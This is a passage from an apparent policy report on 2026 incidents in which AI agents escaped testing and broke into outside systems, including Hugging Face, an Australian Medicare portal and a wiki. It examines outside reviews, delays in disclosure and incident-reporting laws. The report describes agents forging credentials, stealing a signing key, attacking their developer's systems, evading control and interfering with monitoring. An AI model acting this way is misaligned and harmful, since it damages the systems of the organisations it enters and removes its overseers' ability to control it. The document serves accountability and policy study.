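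Apollo Research fairly describes its work as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. It regards the right to explain the conditions and limits of that work publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms are better than those of the summer monitoring pilot, but when Apollo reports that OpenAI withheld evidence, readers learn where to be cautious without learning what the evidence contained.

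The objection about employee-like access is correct on the published terms, which give the assessors less access than Altman promised. An ordinary researcher at OpenAI has Slack, can talk to colleagues without being limited to a list and usually stays longer than a few months. But the assessors can publish a critical report, which an ordinary researcher can't do.

None of the four agreements is mainly about investigating a particular incident, though Apollo and METR might discover one. Mowshowitz points out that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside assessment, but a company that sets the scope of an assessment is likely to leave out its blind spots because it doesn't know where they are.

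### Air accidents and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that AI companies could give investigators the same access that nuclear and aviation companies do, since those companies also have intellectual property to protect. In the United States, civil aviation accidents are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency separate from the regulator that certifies aircraft. The board decides what to examine and writes its own report.

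The National Transportation Safety Board lets an airline or aircraft maker join an investigation as a "party" because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The company supplies experts and may propose findings, but the board can reject those findings. The board can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify.

When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, it controlled the terms of Boeing's participation. In March the board's chair told a Senate committee that Boeing had not supplied the names of the workers on its door team, and Boeing supplied them soon afterwards. In June, after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to its investigative material, though Boeing remained a party to the investigation.

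US law also bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This encourages companies and witnesses to be frank, because they have less to fear from the NTSB's conclusions, which the public can still read. Legal privilege also encourages frankness, but it does so by hiding an expert's conclusions.

The comparison with aviation is limited because an AI agent's intrusion can go unnoticed for months, whereas a crashed aircraft is hard to conceal. Aviation investigators also have flight recorders and decades of common practice. Their full investigations often take a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. An equivalent body for AI would need to publish initial findings quickly, as the NTSB does in its preliminary reports.

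The Cyber Safety Review Board was a closer parallel. The US Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions, with members from government and private companies. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on cooperation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review, published in 2024, examined a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen signing key to forge credentials and read email at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. OpenAI's agents later stole a signing key from OpenAI's package server, also to forge credentials.

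The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a post explaining how the hackers probably obtained the key. It later told the board that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but amended the post only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about a correction. An outside body without subpoena power can evidently still criticize a company severely if it controls its own text and the company cooperates. Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate, because the government was both a victim and a major customer.

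The board was independent of the companies it reviewed, but not of the government, which appointed its members. In January 2025 the department dismissed them, along with the members of its other advisory committees. This ended the board's review of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Who set the scope | Who controlled evidence and interviews | Who paid | Who could redact | Power to compel |
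|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI, though reviewers could request more | No fee; about $400,000 in OpenAI credits | OpenAI | None |
| CrowdStrike at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, as the client | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Both, by agreement | Anthropic | METR's policy is to take no fee | Unclear | None |
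| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | OpenAI, with limits on interviews | Unclear; METR's policy is to take no fee | OpenAI, on limited grounds in Apollo's case | None |
| NTSB | The law assigns the task to the board | The board | The board | The government | The board, within legal limits | Subpoenas |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The government | The government and the board | Companies, voluntarily | The government | The government and the board | None |

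### What the missing powers cost

No reviewer of an AI developer could widen the scope of its review without the developer's consent. As a result, no published outside investigation covers the May and June warnings at OpenAI or most of the attack on the company's own systems. These periods matter most for judging OpenAI's conduct because its staff had their best chances to stop the agents then.

Reviewers can't order a developer to preserve evidence. Investigators could have tested why the agents attacked if OpenAI had kept the main model available in a sealed environment. The company had good security reasons to lock the model down, but it could have done so and still allowed supervised experiments. An investigator with legal powers could have required both.

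Reviewers also lacked free access to staff, so outsiders can't tell whether the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May failed to report it, or somebody received a report and ignored it. A failure to report would call for better training, while an ignored report would call for a change in who may stop a run. To find out which happened, reviewers would need to read the team's messages and interview staff privately.

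When OpenAI removes details of how it trained a model before publication, other laboratories lose information that might help them avoid the same behaviour. Some details could help a rival or an attacker, so reviewers should not publish everything. But the developer should not have the final say on what to withhold, because it benefits from a broad definition of what is confidential.

Financial dependence is probably the easiest kind to reduce. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers and buys computing for them, so that no reviewer relies on the company under investigation. The fund would also help reviewers use a competitor's model to check the analysis. It would not help if a company refused to give reviewers access.

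Subpoenas would let reviewers compel evidence, but staff who face legal questioning may bring lawyers and volunteer less than the nine researchers who spoke with the August reviewers. The NTSB reduces this problem by keeping its reports out of damages suits, and a similar rule could work for AI incidents. When a company cooperates, as Microsoft largely did, control over scope and publication may help reviewers more than subpoenas. A developer could grant that control by contract, but only a legislature can give reviewers the power to compel a developer that refuses.

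## When victims, authorities and the public were told

In 2026, it often took months for anyone to discover an incident, and no review could begin until then. Four dates matter in each case: when the access began, when someone detected it, when the affected party was told, and when the public was told. The delay before detection depends mostly on monitoring. Any delay after the developer knows depends largely on its own decisions, so it is better evidence of how open the company is.

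The table gives these dates for eight cases. The figures in brackets show the time since the access began, as a range where only the month is known. "Unknown" marks dates that the companies do not appear to have published. The Medicare row uses Australian dates.

| Case | Access began | Detected | Affected party told | Made public | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth organization | January | August, by Anthropic (6–8 months) | Unknown | By 10 September (7–8 months) | Discovery while Anthropic collected transcripts for METR |
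| Anthropic: Mythos Preview | 7 April | Unknown | Anthropic itself knew by 21 April (14 days at most) | 21 April (14 days) | Bloomberg's report |
| Anthropic: three organizations | April, for the earliest | By 24 July, by Anthropic (85–114 days) | 27 July, with one not yet reached on 30 July (88–117 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) | A review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki | Unknown; use lasted about two months | By June, by the wiki's moderators; OpenAI's date unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Reuters' report |
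| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September (3–5 months) | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in UTC) | By 12 August, by OpenAI (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) | The Australian prime minister's announcement |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days at most); OpenAI made the connection on 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, by OpenAI (10 days) | Each company's own findings |
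| Meta: one company | July or August | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August (35 days at most) | Unknown; Meta confirmed the case |

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, run by a government agency called Services Australia. In June, according to Information Age's timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a Medicare portal that supplies aggregated statistics to researchers. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The timeline is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

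OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into a government Medicare system while searching old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

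OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at least 29 days after it had discovered the access. It used an address that the agency provides for security tips from the public, and staff checked that inbox once a day. OpenAI wrote that a model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

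The email described the incident as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia at first treated it as one. Its staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, on a Friday afternoon. They began validating the vulnerability on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Senior officials would probably have heard sooner if the email had begun by saying that an OpenAI agent had entered a government server.

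Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then apologised publicly, no later than 29 September, when SBS News published *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

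On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on AI. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He did not defend either decision, and he promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information.

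The email was only five paragraphs long, and Services Australia needed very little of it to start looking for the weakness. OpenAI had some reason to check first, because it was searching billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted a government agency's time. The most concrete consequence of the delay is that anyone else who found the weakness could have used it for at least a month after OpenAI knew, since it was still there in mid-September.

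The government's complaint is therefore fair, although 14 of the 97 days passed after the email arrived. Australia also depended on OpenAI to learn about the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

OpenAI has apparently become faster at disclosing hacks. Kwon told the committee that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours began when the access occurred or when it was detected. If they began when it occurred, this was a large improvement on the earlier 83 days.

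### Who noticed, and where the time went

Only three rows have usable dates in every column: Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, and Anthropic's first three organizations. In all three, most of the time passed before the developer knew what its agents had done. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion after 10 days, 9 of which passed before it knew. In the Medicare case, it did not know for up to 54 of the 97 days. Anthropic did not know for at least 85 of 91 days. If Anthropic had told everyone on the day it found the three incidents, it would have shortened a delay of three or four months by six days. The same promptness would have shortened the Medicare delay by at least six weeks.

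Only some victims noticed the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face detected its intruder, and DSEwiki's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June. But the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. A victim that doesn't know about an intrusion can't press the developer for information, so a developer that is slow to disclose one faces no outside pressure until somebody else finds out.

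The developer was the first to tell the public in only two of the eight cases, both of them Anthropic's. Journalists revealed three cases, Hugging Face and the Australian government revealed one each, and it is unclear what led Meta to confirm its own. Journalists were also the first to report the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system, more than a year after the company told its staff.

The wiki case is the strongest evidence that a developer knew and kept quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, cites a Reuters report that unnamed OpenAI employees had known about the wiki for weeks and said executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, which does not address the claim about executives. The Nightingale researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people linked to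 OpenAI visited the site. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down.

The European Commission may have known about the wiki incident before the public did. On 7 September it confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, complained that he and Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face intrusion and that the company had refused to answer. After Reuters published its story, OpenAI acknowledged on X that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The lack of a standard may explain some hesitation to report the wiki incident, since anyone could edit the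 wiki, but it is a weaker excuse in the Medicare case, where an agent had broken into a server that the owner needed to repair.

Half of the eight cases are connected. Anthropic had held transcripts of its break-ins since the spring or earlier, but did not start its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The review found the first three organizations, and Anthropic found the fourth while preparing for METR's inquiry. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a search it ran after the Hugging Face case. Without the Hugging Face case, some of these intrusions might have become known much later or not at all.

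The table covers only eight cases at four companies, and only three of the cases have a full set of dates, which is too few to rank the companies. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, while Anthropic took three days to send its July notices. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organizations about its agents, but the dates of nearly all those notices are unknown. The table also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet. Those have already gone undetected for longer, so the usual delay before detection is probably longer than these figures suggest.

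### What the first statements left out

An early statement can give people the wrong idea. Hugging Face published within days, before it knew what had attacked it, and suggested two possibilities that were both wrong: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open model that had none. But it was open about its uncertainty, and its warning gave users a chance to replace their credentials without waiting for a full account.

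OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described a model that escaped during a test and searched for answers. It did not mention the alert of 27 June, the server failure in early July, or the agents' message board. Investigators had been working for only two days, so OpenAI may not have connected these events yet. But its own responders had dealt with the alert and the server failure, and readers needed to know about both to judge whether the company could have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed them in its August report.

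In between, OpenAI added dated updates above the original text. On 28 July, it changed its description of the main model to a prototype, named Artifactory as the software with the unknown flaw, and disclosed that agents had used "a few" outside accounts in other evaluations, in addition to the four in this attack. The next day, it named CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as outside participants in its investigation.

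The 28 July update also stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in "exploiting Hugging Face". In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the renewed attack on its own systems on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, its next major model, although its later training was different. The two statements can both be true, because the first concerned only Hugging Face. But someone who read only the July update could reasonably have concluded that the next product had no connection with any of the models involved in the incidents.

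OpenAI's larger omission was the Medicare breach in Australia. Its security team had known about the breach for at least two weeks when OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, but Services Australia still did not know. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months, but the public learned about the breach only from Albanese on 24 September. OpenAI had a decent reason to wait in September, because the Australian government was still investigating, but it had no such reason in August.

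Once the breach was public, OpenAI told Information Age that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but its email to Services Australia had also mentioned program files, settings and the test file. The government's first account was incomplete too. Marles said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", but according to the documents tabled in November, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

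On 29 July, Hugging Face corrected its later timeline to make clear that the agents had compromised a customer's application at Modal, not Modal itself. The distinction mattered to Modal because its business depends on isolating customers from one another. Fortune reported that Hugging Face made the change "quietly". According to Dubach, the same edit also toned down a claim about test answers. He argues that public reporting fails when a company changes a claim silently, not when it makes a dated correction, which preserves what the company knew at each point. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer OpenAI's practice of leaving the old text in place under its updates.

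Anthropic corrected its July post on 3 August to fix the name of the test in OpenAI's case. A more important revision, about the data that Opus 4.7 had downloaded and deleted, appeared in a separate assessment in September, so people who read only the July post get a milder account of what happened to the victim. Anthropic confirmed an investigation into the Mythos group in a statement to Bloomberg, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, but did not say when the access began or how many people had it.

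### Victims without names

Anthropic did not name the three organizations in its July post. OpenAI calls the owner of the storage service "Organization 1", and the companies that Google's and Meta's models entered have not been publicly identified either.

There are good reasons not to name the victims. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and similar openings, and publishing a name would direct other intruders to a company that might not have fixed them. The victims also did not choose to take part in an AI test, and some may fear losing customers. Anthropic said it withheld most of the transcripts to protect these organizations.

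Withholding the victims' names mainly hurts people whose data those victims hold. If the database rows that Opus 4.7 reached describe customers, those customers can't tell from Anthropic's posts that they are affected, and it is not publicly known whether the victim told them. Withholding names can also delay warnings to the victims. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organization, and because it had not published the name, nobody who knew the organization could pass the message on.

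## What laws require developers to report

Developers mostly decided for themselves when to send these notices and what to put in them. Three laws written for advanced AI require developers to report incidents to a public authority: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. None of them requires the developer to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have complied with all three without emailing Services Australia about the Medicare portal.

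### The three reporting laws

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law regulating developers of frontier models. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

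- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

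A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a specified action by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

New York has adopted the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference is the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating.

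In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may show they comply with the Act in other ways. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must still report under Article 55 but has no fixed deadline.

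| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | A serious incident; the code's list includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
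| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2028 | The code does not require publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

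In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Hugging Face intrusion happened about three weeks before enforcement began.

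The European code requires more detailed reports than California does. California requires the date, a short statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the code, the first report must describe the chain of events, the harm, the victim and the developer's response. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They must also look for incidents in press reports, social media posts and research papers, where several of OpenAI's cases first became public.

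For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The American penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer has to report but faces no fine under either American law if it doesn't. Suppliers such as Irregular have no duty to report unless they train frontier models themselves.

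### Outsiders who use a model without taking its weights

What the Mythos Preview group did falls outside every part of the California definition. The first part requires access to the weights, and the group apparently only used the model. One could argue that using the model is indirect access, but the law would still require a death or an injury, and the group reportedly built simple websites.

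The second part also requires harm, so it does not apply either. The third refers to "loss of control", which the law does not define. The phrase normally describes a model that escapes its developer's direction, but Mythos Preview apparently did what its users told it to do. The fourth part covers only deception by the model, so the group's attempts to avoid Anthropic's attention do not count.

On the most natural reading, the injury requirement also applies to stolen weights, so a rival or a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. In SB 53's whistleblower provisions, the definition of a critical safety incident also includes damage to property, but that broader wording only helps determine which employees are protected and does not extend the developer's duty to report.

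The European code is more open to interpretation. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the exfiltration of weights. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage. The group used a running service and apparently reached no storage, but other breaches can also count because the glossary defines "including" as introducing an open list.

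Another difficulty is that the code covers breaches that resulted from the involvement of the developer's model, whereas in April a contractor's access led to the use of the model. Anthropic probably had no clear duty to report under the code. If it did, and if it first learned of the group on 21 April, the deadline was 26 April.

### An agent that enters another company's systems

The July intrusion looks much more like the events that California's legislators had in mind. Agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had directed, and they evaded their developer's control. Both kinds of conduct appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody was physically injured, and no public account suggests damage near $1 billion. A court would probably reject the argument that any harm from such conduct counts as harm from a catastrophic risk, whatever its size, because that reading would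 leave the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion with little purpose.

The injury requirement also excludes the intrusion as a loss of control, although OpenAI has reportedly told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. That leaves deception, the only part of the definition that requires no actual harm. It has four elements, and the agents' conduct meets some of them better than others:

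- **Deceptive techniques.** The law doesn't define these. Breaking through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive. Forging an administrator's credentials is, at least in the sense that a system accepts a false identity as real.
- **Against the developer.** The forged credentials were for OpenAI's own systems. What the agents did at Hugging Face deceived somebody else.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but only of practice machines. Nobody designed it to find out whether agents would subvert OpenAI's controls, so this exception probably doesn't apply.
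- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The law offers no test for this. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack are fairly good evidence of increased risk, but OpenAI could reply that the model was a prototype that the public would never use.

The attack on OpenAI itself, which had no outside victim, is therefore the part of the July events most likely to be reportable in California. The break-in at Hugging Face probably was not reportable on its own.

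Anthropic's incidents are further from the definition. Its models already had an open internet connection, so they did not have to deceive Anthropic to attack anyone. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 deceived only outsiders, so its conduct would not meet the second element.

The European code explicitly mentions cyberattacks, and it requires a developer to report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report. The deadline would have been 23 July under New York's law and 4 August under California's, if those laws had applied. Two doubts remain.

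The first concerns harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a company could argue that a cyberattack without any of these results is not a serious incident. But the code lists those results separately, with their own deadlines, and its entry for cyberattacks would add almost nothing if an attack counted only when it caused one of them. The Commission can also point out that theft of personal data may breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

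It is also unclear whether the Act covers OpenAI's research model, the main model in the attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI calls its research model a prototype. The code, however, covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" and includes versions of a model with few or no safeguards. The exclusion would not settle whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because GPT‑5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part. Nor would it help Anthropic with Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, though it might with its unreleased research model.

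Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may learn very little. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, though officials may share the reports with other parts of government. California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027. Most of the best-known incidents of 2026 seem to fall outside the definition, so the summary could be very short, and readers might wrongly conclude that few incidents occurred that year.

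Other provisions of SB 53 apply even without a critical safety incident. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework, which must cover the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If OpenAI departed from its own framework in June or July, California could seek a penalty, however small the damage at Hugging Face. New York's law has almost the same provisions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

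### Duties under general law

Older data and cybersecurity laws may apply when the AI laws don't. But they were written for organizations that suffer an intrusion, and most of their duties fall on the victim.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization that controls personal data must tell a supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. California requires businesses to notify residents within 30 days when an intruder acquires certain kinds of personal information, such as medical details or account logins.

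These deadlines normally start when the victim discovers the incident. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so they could hardly have notified anyone until Anthropic contacted them. A developer that waits a month to tell a victim may delay the victim's own legal notices by the same amount.

A developer can also have direct duties. OpenAI controls its users' data, so it might have to issue notices itself if the 53 images from ChatGPT users that its agents reportedly put online showed identifiable people. If an agent copies another company's database, the developer then holds personal data that it never asked for, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it must notify the people in the database.

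Two cyber-incident laws have a similar limit, because they concern incidents in the reporting organization's own systems. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organizations in listed sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also provides for a 72-hour deadline, for organizations covered by an implementing rule. These laws therefore fit the compromise of OpenAI's research cluster better than the incident involving Hugging Face's servers, provided that OpenAI belongs to a listed sector.

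US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This requirement applies to Meta and to Google's owner, Alphabet, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held in July. The rules define an incident as something that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them, so they did not clearly cover the case in which Meta's model broke into another firm. Meta would have had to tell investors about it only if the consequences for Meta were serious enough to require disclosure under other rules.

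### Audits and the White House accord

Reporting requirements depend on the developer noticing an incident and deciding that it qualifies. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires scheduled audits, which can uncover incidents that the developer missed or classified too leniently. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and publish how much those assessors were involved, but a developer could lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

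Illinois SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That would have helped with poor auditors, but it would not have required any laboratory to accept an audit.

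The European code requires outside assessors to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and to be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The August review at OpenAI might have had trouble meeting this standard, given how much the reviewers depended on the company.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry one out could still face legal consequences for misleading its customers. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on a theory of this kind.

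### Subpoenas, inquiries and California's lawsuit

The first official demands came in early August, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In their letter, quoted by City & State Pennsylvania (2026), they also claimed that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks penalties in a later lawsuit, even though the letter is not a court order.

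California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK. On 16 November the state filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court that AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes as 31 pages long. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

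California brings its two claims under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems. Public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

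The allegation of misleading statements seems the stronger of the two. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state contends that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own August report, which describes the early warnings and the gaps in monitoring. A court would still have to compare the exact assurances with what the company knew when it made them. The state also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to interfere with its monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That behaviour is the closest of anything disclosed so far to the deception that SB 53 requires developers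 to report.

The nuisance claim is harder to prove because most of the known victims are individual organizations, and the wider danger to the public has largely not materialized. The state therefore has to persuade a court that the risk itself affects a considerable number of people.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misalignment. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outside systems. That may be a good argument against the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

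California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties for the two named defendants would total about $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, which could make the total much larger. No court has ruled on California's requests or on how to count the violations.

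An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the intrusion in September.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. It has confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the DSEwiki case. The law may not have required that report, since a company unsure whether an incident qualifies may file one as a precaution.

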